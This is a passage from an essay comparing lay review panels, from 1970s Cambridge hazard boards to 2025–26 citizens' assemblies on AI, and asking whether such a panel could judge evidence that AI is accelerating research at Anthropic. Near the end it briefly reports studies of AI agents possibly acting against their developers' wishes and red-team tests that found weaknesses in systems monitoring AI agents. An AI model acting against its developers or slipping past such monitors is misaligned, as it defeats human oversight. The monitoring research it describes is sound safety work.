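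The committee's other main proposal was less carefully drafted, even though ten members had relevant degrees. The proposed ordinance would have regulated highly toxic substances in general, with no minimum quantity for chemical weapons or closely related chemicals. MIT officials objected that the rules would cover many substances used in ordinary research without making anyone safer. The city had not adopted the proposal by early 1986.

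### The court's ruling

Massachusetts's highest court upheld the ban by four votes to one in *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985). Chief Justice Hennessey's opinion applied a test very lenient to the regulator, under which the firm had to show that the regulation had no conceivable ground. Since the committee, the consultants and the firm's safety director all accepted that a release was possible, the need for a ban was at least "fairly debatable", and the judges would not substitute their opinion for the commissioner's.

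The firm had also warned that if every city did the same, the country could not study chemical weapons. The court called this too hypothetical. Only one other city had considered the question, and the government could use its own bases.

The ruling therefore confirms that Cambridge had the power to refuse, but not that the committee assessed the risk well, because a much worse report could have passed the same test.

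Justice Lynch, who dissented, examined the evidence more closely. He pointed out that the commissioner had issued the ban before receiving the studies, by which time there was strong pressure to justify it. He also thought the commissioner could not reasonably judge the odds from phrases such as "very unlikely". When Arthur D. Little offered to use smaller amounts, the city replied that the ban also applied to other laboratories, which might use more. Lynch answered that the studies covered only Arthur D. Little.

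His last two criticisms are hard to answer. The first applies less strongly to the committee, because the council had called for it almost five months before the ban. Still, the committee's members began work knowing what the health commissioner wanted, unlike the 1976 board's members.

### What a refusal adds

The 1984 committee opposed work for the Department of Defense that was already under way in a finished laboratory with every permit. This is a counterexample to the view, which a sceptic could form from the 1977 verdict alone, that a local panel will always approve what a powerful institution wants and attach a few conditions to save face.

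The two verdicts also fit the evidence, which could well have led a competent panel to permit the K-12 research and refuse the work with sarin. Sarin was known to kill people in tiny doses, and consultants could estimate how far a cloud would spread. Nobody had shown that K-12 carrying foreign DNA could make anyone ill, and feeding tests suggested that it would not settle in the gut.

Public sympathy would also explain this pattern. Molecular biologists had campaigned hard for recombinant DNA research and talked about curing disease. Few other scientists defended Arthur D. Little, whose work was applied and probably secret. Some committee members thought all chemical weapons research was morally wrong, which is a legitimate view about whether the work is acceptable but has no bearing on the chance of a leak. Separating the two explanations would require a panel that refused a dangerous project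 from a popular institution, or approved a safe one from an unpopular institution.

The refusal is also weaker evidence about lay people than about local panels, because most members were specialists and the chairman had spent years studying such disputes.

### Consensus conferences

Both Cambridge panels depended on a city manager's choice of members, and nobody could repeat either of them. The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up in the 1980s to encourage public debate, developed a more standard design called the consensus conference. It borrowed the idea from NIH, which had been using panels of medical experts to judge treatments, and gave the experts' seats to lay people. The usual procedure is:

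1. The organisers advertise for volunteers or write to residents at random. They pick about fifteen applicants who differ in age, sex, education, occupation and home region.
2. The panel spends two weekends learning about the subject from background material and writes the questions it wants answered.
3. The panel helps choose the experts who will answer them.
4. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts give their answers and the panel questions them.
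5. The panel writes a report by itself, looking for as much agreement as it can find. The experts may correct factual errors before publication but may not change the conclusions.

The first of these conferences, in 1987, covered gene technology in industry and agriculture. The Danish parliament afterwards excluded genetically modified animals from its first national biotechnology research programme, as the panel had wanted, although other pressures may have contributed.

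Britain copied the design in November 1994 for a conference on plant biotechnology. A government research council paid for it. The council also funded work in the field, a conflict of interest much like NIH's in 1976, so it helped that the Science Museum in London organised the event and that the panel of 16 volunteers wrote its own questions. The panel gave the technology qualified support and asked for clear labelling of modified food.

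This design fixes some of the Cambridge board's weaknesses. The selection rules are public, so others can apply them. Step 5 gives specialists a chance to catch technical mistakes that lay members may not know they have made. Several panels could also consider the same question separately, and if they disagreed, the public would learn that the answer depended on who served on the panel.

The design has its own weaknesses. Volunteers are probably more interested in the subject than most people, and the organisers have a lot of influence through the background material. The panel also has less time, with two weekends and a three-day conference giving it about 56 hours at eight hours a day, compared with the Cambridge board's hundred. Its report is only advice, which a parliament can ignore more easily than a city council can ignore a board it set up to end a local crisis.

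### Experiments with mock jurors

Berger defended lay judgment of technical hazards by pointing to the jury system, which relies on ordinary people to weigh arguments from all sides. The use of juries shows that societies trust lay people with such decisions, but not that lay people make them well. Researchers can test how well jurors decide by showing many people the same trial and varying one detail between them, which no one can do with a real panel.

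Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused a man's illness. They varied the strength of an expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. When the testimony was easy to follow, jurors relied on its content, and credentials made little difference. When it was highly complex, jurors found the expert with better credentials more persuasive.

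A test much like this one would have shown whether the Cambridge board was reasoning or deferring. The result suggests that lay people defer when they can't follow the argument, not simply by nature. If so, much depends on whether a panel has the time and the right to make experts explain themselves. The Cambridge board had both, while the mock jurors watched a recording and could not ask questions.

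Another experiment tested whether lay people notice bad science. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009), Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave 248 people eligible for jury service a summary of a trial in which an expert described a study. Depending on the version they read, the study was sound, lacked a comparison group, had a second factor that could explain the result, or was run by a researcher who might have influenced it.

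Of the three flaws, only a missing comparison group led participants to rate the evidence lower, and none changed their verdicts. This is worrying for any lay panel that hears one expert without a critic, but less so for one like the Cambridge board, which heard opposing scientists who had every reason to point out each other's mistakes. An opponent may still miss a flaw or explain it badly, so a panel would be wise to have its own adviser on research methods.

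Valerie Hans, David Kaye and colleagues (2011), in *Science in the Jury Box*, tested comprehension more directly. They showed 480 people from a jury pool a videotaped criminal trial with expert testimony about mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers and which can link a hair to a suspect. The jurors understood the evidence moderately well overall, though some made errors in definitions and inferences. Those with more education and more science and mathematics courses did better. This suggests that the Cambridge board, which included two physicians, a nurse and an engineer, understood more than eight residents chosen at random would have.

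All three experiments used short presentations about past events, and two concerned a single trial that centred on an expert's finding. No participants had to spend months studying a hazard of unknown size or design precautions against it. The experiments are good evidence of the mistakes lay people tend to make, but weaker evidence of how many a long study with opposing witnesses would correct.

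| Body | Selection | Evidence | Time | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference, 1975 | Scientists invited by the organisers, plus four lawyers | Technical talks; leading opponents absent | Three and a half days | Advice to NIH | Most research to resume with safeguards |
| Cambridge review board, 1976–77 | Residents chosen by the city manager | Opposing witnesses, documents and a debate | About 100 hours over four months | Advice to the city | Research allowed with added conditions |
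| Arthur D. Little committee, 1984 | Specialists and residents appointed by the city manager on the council's recommendations | Consultants' worst-case calculations; presentations by the firm | About six months | Advice to the city | Work judged unacceptable; ban upheld in court |
| British consensus conference, 1994 | Volunteers chosen for variety | Experts answering the panel's own questions | Two weekends and three days | Advice to the public and government | Qualified support, with labelling |

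## What lay panels on AI have been asked to judge

Several groups of ordinary people, some chosen more carefully than the Cambridge board, have spent days deliberating about AI. Nearly all considered questions about what is acceptable, such as when a government should use AI and what it should tell residents. As of December 2026, no panel drawn by lot appears to have judged a catastrophic risk, the chance of losing control of an AI system, or the release of a particular model. The clearest question about hazard was put to the audience of a public talk.

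### Snohomish County's assembly, 2026

In the spring of 2026, residents of Snohomish County in Washington State spent three weekends working out how their county government should use AI. Reporters had found city employees in the state using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Two county councillors then sponsored a resolution supporting a civic assembly, a group of randomly selected residents who study an issue and give advice.

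Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the Snohomish County assembly. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand, partly to reach people without a permanent address. From those who replied, they chose a group that resembled the county's population. Members received $500 each, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). They included a software engineer who used AI every day and a school employee who was "very against AI".

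KNKX, a local radio station whose reporter spoke to the group, counted 29 members, but National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give 40. Each member worked for about 40 hours, which comes to about 1,160 hours for 29 members or 1,600 for 40. New America's total of "more than 1,000" hours fits the smaller group better. Forty may have been the target, or 11 people may have dropped out, which could have made the group less representative.

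The speakers included academics, a law professor, the head of a government technology company and a former prime minister of Norway, but no county employees. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, which was probably a mistake. The Cambridge board had heard from laboratory technicians without giving them a vote. When the Snohomish members learned of Cora, a tool that helps emergency call operators decide what to ask, they worried that the county would replace the operators with AI. Nobody who ran Cora was there to tell them how often it failed or what the county planned.

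One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15 percent, while others wanted a limit of about 5 percent. An audit can answer the hazard question of how often a system errs, but the members were arguing about how many errors to accept. A sensible limit would depend on the errors' consequences and how often employees make the same ones. Fifteen percent might be tolerable for a first draft of a newsletter but not for advice on a heart attack.

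Recommendations needed 80 percent support, and 35 passed. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, failed with 79 percent. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it and one more vote would have carried it. Because six members could block any proposal, those that passed had broad support, but the rule also favours mild proposals.

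The assembly wanted humans to make all final decisions and staff to disclose when they used AI to answer an email. It also asked for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. One assembly member, Mhindra Lukka, wanted this board to classify each system by risk and work out how to audit it. The members therefore left the hazard questions to a later body that would include specialists. That was sensible, but their work is therefore little evidence of how well they could have answered those questions themselves.

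Their questions showed their competence more clearly. Al Hleileh, the technology executive who spoke to them, said they wanted to know who was accountable when an algorithm influenced a permit decision, and what would happen to their data if someone bought the supplier. Clem had examined the NIH guidelines in much the same way in 1976.

The organisers' question limited what the members could conclude. According to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, they asked how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient", which assumes that it should. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to "stop everything", realised that this was "completely not an option". Some members also complained that facilitators steered them away from the environmental effects of data centres. They wrote their own recommendations on the subject, which the organisers eventually agreed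 to include as an appendix.

The council had promised beforehand to officially receive the proposals and respond to them. It recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, 2026), but this did not make any of the proposals law.

### The Swiss assembly, November 2025

The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland together with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the selection in unusual detail:

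1. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and the organisers sent each person a questionnaire.
2. 734 people answered, of whom 177 were willing and able to attend for four days.
3. A weighted draw picked 40 of the volunteers, with better odds for people from under-represented groups.

The weighting corrected some of the bias among volunteers. About 49 percent of them had a university-level education, compared with 44 percent of those who answered the questionnaire and 37.5 percent of the final group. The weighting could not correct for interest in the subject, since only 2.5 percent of the people who got a letter had volunteered.

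On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, explained how AI works, and two members of parliament discussed regulation and data security. Salathé and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ spoke on the second day. The panel members then chose their own issues, narrowed eight themes to five, and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

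In the questionnaire, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59 percent were as concerned about job losses. Yet four of the 20 proposals concern work and none deals specifically with loss of control. That subject comes up only in the preamble, where members call for limits on AI's ability to make decisions on its own. The speakers' choice of topics may explain this, or members may have found it easier to write proposals about retraining than about uncontrollable machines. The 40 members may also have had different worries from the 734 respondents.

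EPFL's centre and a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, paid for the assembly. The centre also supplied the main speaker. One proposal calls for lasting public funding of AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. Clem would surely have asked about that. The members saw no problem and rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. Their rating is good evidence that the organisers were courteous and seemed fair, but people new to a subject find it hard to notice what a speaker has left out.

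The 39 members who completed the exit survey reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The final report calls the change statistically significant but does not give its size. The members may have learned that some of their fears were unfounded, or they may have warmed to AI after four days with likeable AI researchers.

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they discuss a subject, on proposals from Colorado's AI law. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67 to help separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news. The law covers algorithms that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Participants considered what the companies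 that build and use these algorithms should owe consumers, so even this well-designed study asked about acceptability and did not concern frontier AI.

### Dividing a budget for AI safety

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that dealt more directly with frontier AI. Each of 746 people was asked to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. On privacy, for example, the options were getting consent to use personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data.

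Each participant tried three methods. In one, they argued their case in a discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Most people preferred to speak for themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness.

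These results measure how people felt about the process. A good division of a safety budget depends partly on how likely each harm is and how much the money would reduce it, but the experiment had no correct answer to check allocations against. The participants also never deliberated with another person, so the study provides little evidence about how a panel reasons together.

Before the human study, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among AI agents representing simulated people, to see what gave an agent influence. They calculated the similarity between a person's preferred budget and the group's by adding up the differences, halving the total and subtracting it from 100. If someone wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

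Agents had more influence when they spoke later, and when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Telling them to use structured logic instead of personal stories made no significant difference. People may behave differently from language models, but anyone who lets AI agents speak for a panel has reason to worry if length and stubbornness bring more influence than argument does.

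In an earlier version of the experiment, the agents had to write a policy statement on large groups of AI agents working together, and they agreed at the earliest possible moment every time. The researchers switched to budgets because, in a budget, more for one priority means less for another. Human panels can also agree easily on general aims, such as the Swiss assembly's "Fight cybercrime", so near-unanimous support for a broad statement is weak evidence of careful judgment.

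### An audience's estimate of extinction risk

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked people at a public event at Harvard to judge a hazard: how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer and researcher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Of the about 180 people there, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

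| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

The jump in the median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one.

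Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on the five-point scale, a large increase after about an hour on a question that divides specialists.

Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as people updating their beliefs. That may be right, since a newcomer who hears a good argument should change their mind more than someone who already knew it. But a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a second audience that heard an equally skilled speaker argue the other side, or a question with a known answer.

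The audience was also far from a cross-section of the public, because people had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, though the survey was anonymous and the paper openly describes its limits. Kestin raised objections, but no expert who believed them was there to argue for them. Unlike the Cambridge board, the audience did not have to agree on a decision. Still, the study shows why a panel needs time and opposing witnesses, since a single hour with one advocate moved many newcomers toward the advocate's view.

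### Public input at AI companies since 2022

The best-known company exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles it calls a constitution. It worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to gather principles from about 1,000 Americans, then trained a model on them. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the first model's performance as equal or superior.

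In this rare case, researchers could measure how public input affected a technical product, and ordinary people's principles did not make the model worse. The participants said how an AI system should behave, which is a question of values, and nobody asked them whether the model was dangerous or whether Anthropic should release it.

Anthropic did not make the exercise its normal practice. Landemore writes that a small internal team wrote the company's new constitution, published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. In 2025 the company had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but the users did not deliberate with one another.

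OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, a political theorist who advised that programme and campaigns for citizens' assemblies, says the programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

Meta convened larger groups. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in its virtual reality service. Two later forums covered generative AI, including what chatbots should tell users about themselves and how long companies should keep data. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States attended one of them. A further forum in November 2025 included other companies and asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs the forums, quotes Meta's Rob Sherman as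 saying they help companies develop "products that are responsive to public opinion". That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it concerns what customers want more than what might harm them.

The Collective Intelligence Project also ran an exercise on ranking AI risks in 2023. This was partly a hazard question, because people ranking risks need some idea of how likely each one is as well as how much it matters. But CIP (2023) found that participants cared more about good governance than about specific risks. They wanted regulation and did not want society to rely too heavily on technology that nobody understood.

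### The questions sorted

An Irish jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations on AI in health care, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a jury in Brussels that considered an imaginary AI system for sharing out electricity during a shortage. Nobody had built the system, so the jurors had no record of its failures to judge.

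| Exercise | Question | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County, 2026 | How should the county use AI, and what error rate is too high? | Acceptability |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | Which AI issues matter most, and what should society and politicians do? | Acceptability |
| Poll on Colorado's law, 2025 | What should companies that build or use decision-making algorithms owe consumers? | Acceptability |
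| Google DeepMind, 2026 | How should a budget be split among safety priorities? | Mostly acceptability |
| Harvard event, 2026 | How likely is AI to cause extinction or severe disempowerment? | Hazard |
| Harvard event, 2026 | Should reducing that risk be a global priority? | Acceptability |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Which principles should an AI model follow? | Acceptability |
| Risk ranking, 2023 | Which AI risks matter most? | Both |
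| Meta's forums on generative AI | How should chatbots treat users and their data? | Acceptability |
| Irish jury, 2024 | How should health services use AI? | Acceptability |
| Brussels jury | How should AI share out scarce electricity? | Acceptability |

The Cambridge board's main difficulty was choosing between experts who disagreed about a hazard, and none of these groups appears to have faced that choice. The Snohomish assembly heard speakers with different perspectives, but the recommendations KNKX describes did not depend on which speaker was right about a danger.

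None of the groups could impose conditions either. The Cambridge board also lacked that power, but Harvard and MIT were waiting for its report. Snohomish County was already using Cora, licence plate cameras and Microsoft's Copilot assistant when its assembly met. "Why are we here if they're already using this," one member asked when they saw the list. Companies that consult the public on AI can ignore the answers.

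The shortage of hazard questions may be deliberate. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secret information. This is persuasive for an emergency but less so for a slower dispute about a hazard, and the AI panels so far provide almost no evidence on how lay people would handle one.

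Loss of control did come up in *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, a Peace Magazine discussion among people who had volunteered to take part. When the chair asked whether someone needed to act now to make sure AI could not get out of control, one member replied that the issue was governance, not the design of AI. The people who ranked risks in 2023 had shifted the subject in much the same way.

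The most direct proposal for a panel on frontier AI is *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), a September 2026 essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang. It calls for a citizens' assembly, independent of the companies and national governments, to consider how fast frontier AI should advance. Independent evaluators would look inside the companies' systems and report what they found. How fast to advance is a question of acceptability, but the members could hardly answer it without some view of how dangerous the systems are, and the evaluators might well disagree about that.

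## Whether a Cambridge-style board could judge a frontier AI risk

In the autumn of 2026, experts disagreed about how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This dispute is closer to the one in Cambridge than anything the AI panels have considered, because it moves from a disputed fact to a choice of safeguards. The fear is that each model will help build a better one, a loop called recursive self-improvement, until models become too capable for anyone to test or control in time.

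### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of the question. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts, its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

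1. Anthropic combines its models' results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. From this and other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.
2. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the change.
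3. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its estimate from test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the methods fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result.

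The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found these numbers alarming. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took them to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Raising METR's factor of two to the power of 0.8, AI's share of the speed-up, gives a similar figure, 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 for a total speed-up of 1.3, and 2.4 for a total of 3. The group now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and it wants the whole industry to pause.

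Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is much more doubtful. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, is unlikely and that full automation is a long way off.

Much of the disagreement is about the parts of research that AI does not yet do well. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree, has modelled why a large increase in coding speed need not speed up research by the same amount. Suppose coding takes 50 hours of a 100-hour project and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project then takes 55 hours, a speed-up of only 1.8 times, and even instant coding could only double the speed. For research to go much faster, AI would also have to become good at choosing which experiments to run. Lifland and colleagues expect this soon because they extrapolate the recent trend. METR found that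 AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

### The case for using the Cambridge procedure

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, revisited the Cambridge hearings in "Recombining Representation", a 2026 essay in *Science*. In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, he says that technologies change but the ways people weigh their promise and risks "are often familiar". Cambridge Day also draws a parallel between recombinant DNA and AI, and reports that the city held a town hall about AI in 2025.

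Campos is probably right about how people think. But the Cambridge board also had favourable circumstances, and the case for copying it depends on six premises:

1. Critics as expert as the proponents will testify.
2. The evidence is open to the board.
3. The issue divides into safeguards that someone can check.
4. A standard exists that the board can amend.
5. The facts hold still for months.
6. Someone can enforce the board's conditions.

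### Expert critics

Cambridge had distinguished scientists on both sides, and a board on AI could easily find opposing witnesses too. Erdil and the AI Futures forecasters already argue in public. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate in September about incidents involving AI agents, according to METR's *Updates* (2026).

However, the Cambridge critics often knew the facts firsthand. Jonathan King could describe infections in his own laboratory, and Ruth Hubbard worked in the building that Harvard wanted to convert. Outside forecasters know much less about what happens inside Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues named METR's study as the biggest single reason for their new forecast, so a board that heard from both METR and the forecasters might mistake what was mostly one piece of evidence for two.

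Anthropic also does not fit the role that Harvard played. Harvard's molecular biologists said their work was safe, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the same time. Fast progress attracts investors but may also attract regulators, so Anthropic had reasons both to overstate its speed and to understate it. A board could not simply assume that the company's evidence was biased in one direction.

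### Evidence that Anthropic removed

In 1976 the main problem was that data did not exist. The NIH guidelines and the feeding tests with K-12 were public, and board members who asked a witness for data soon learned when there was none. Much of the data on AI research exists, but Anthropic has not made it public.

The terms of METR's study let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it told readers that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

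The bottlenecks matter most because they largely determine whether research will keep accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis. A board choosing between Erdil and Lifland would want that analysis first. Mowshowitz also concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that ability jumped once and the pace otherwise stayed the same. A careful board with only public data could therefore have good reasons to reject METR's conclusion and still be wrong.

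Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a public version can mislead without containing a false statement. Brinsa reports that in the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Less than two" and "about two" both describe 1.97 accurately, but "less than two" is more reassuring.

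Redactions do not always do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it marked otherwise. That study was about whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, while the November study was about how a company makes progress faster, which its competitors would like to know.

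### Outside evaluators' access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to leave out certain sensitive information.

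Anthropic said it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead. In the November study, however, METR could share its conclusions but not most of its best evidence.

The company's control over access would also limit a board. During the eleven-week study, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Asking why a company cancelled a check takes no technical knowledge, and the Cambridge board would have been well placed to keep asking because it could return to an unanswered question week after week.

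A UK House of Commons committee has already tried to get the missing evidence. On 4 December 2026, Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to give the committee the full study. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the material could speed up other developers and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same heading, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

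Byrne's argument against publication is good, because anyone worried about fast AI progress should also worry about teaching every developer how to go faster. But it is a much weaker argument against letting a few people read the study in confidence.

If the evidence is too secret to show a panel of residents, who might leak it, technical staff employed by the public could read it in full and answer the board's questions, such as whether any of the removed material pointed to a slower rate. Specialists have security problems too. METR reported two incidents in 2026, in one of which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though it believed that no sensitive information was lost.

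The board would then have to trust its staff, but it could at least choose and question them. Access would narrow the dispute without ending it, because much of the removed evidence had, according to METR, "multiple plausible interpretations".

### Safeguards that an inspector could check

The Cambridge board did not need to know how large the risk was, because most of its conditions helped either way. An inspector could also check most of them. Some proposals for AI have both advantages, but a speed limit does not.

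White writes that Amodei has proposed legislation that includes "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement". Suppose a law set the limit at 1.5 times the old rate of progress. METR's main estimate from test scores was 1.9, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates from other methods ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Depending on the method, Anthropic might be within the limit or well over it. The EK2 rule on weakened bacteria was much easier to apply, because a laboratory could count how many survived a test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models and finds that AI progress is also becoming harder to measure.

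A waiting period is easier to check. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model and imposing a 14-day wait on AI self-improvement. Anyone can check whether 14 days have passed, provided that the rule defines when the period starts. It is harder to say whether 14 days is long enough. If the purpose is to let outsiders examine a new model's effects on research, 14 days looks short compared with the eleven weeks METR spent.

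A British MP, in a question printed in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), described the same company as having paused a model's *release*. The difference matters because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, where the danger of self-improvement lies. The Ars Technica version is probably more accurate, since it comes from reporting on the decision itself, but a board should make the company state exactly what it has promised to stop.

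Two other safeguards are closer to the ones Cambridge adopted. One would require companies to tell a public official the date on which a new model becomes available to most employees. Brinsa reports that METR found this date very useful, because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it. The other would require companies to let outsiders test the systems that monitor their AI agents. METR's staff did this for three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026, and they did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found new weaknesses both times. This is much like testing an airlock, and it is worth doing whether AI has made research 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

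### A standard to amend

The Cambridge board started from detailed federal guidelines, whereas a board on AI would have to start mostly from rules the companies wrote for themselves. King's complaint about the tobacco industry writing tobacco rules was an exaggeration in 1976, when NIH wrote the guidelines, but it describes company safety policies fairly well.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and people disagree about whether the company has crossed it. In August Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the company had crossed its threshold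 for "dramatic acceleration".

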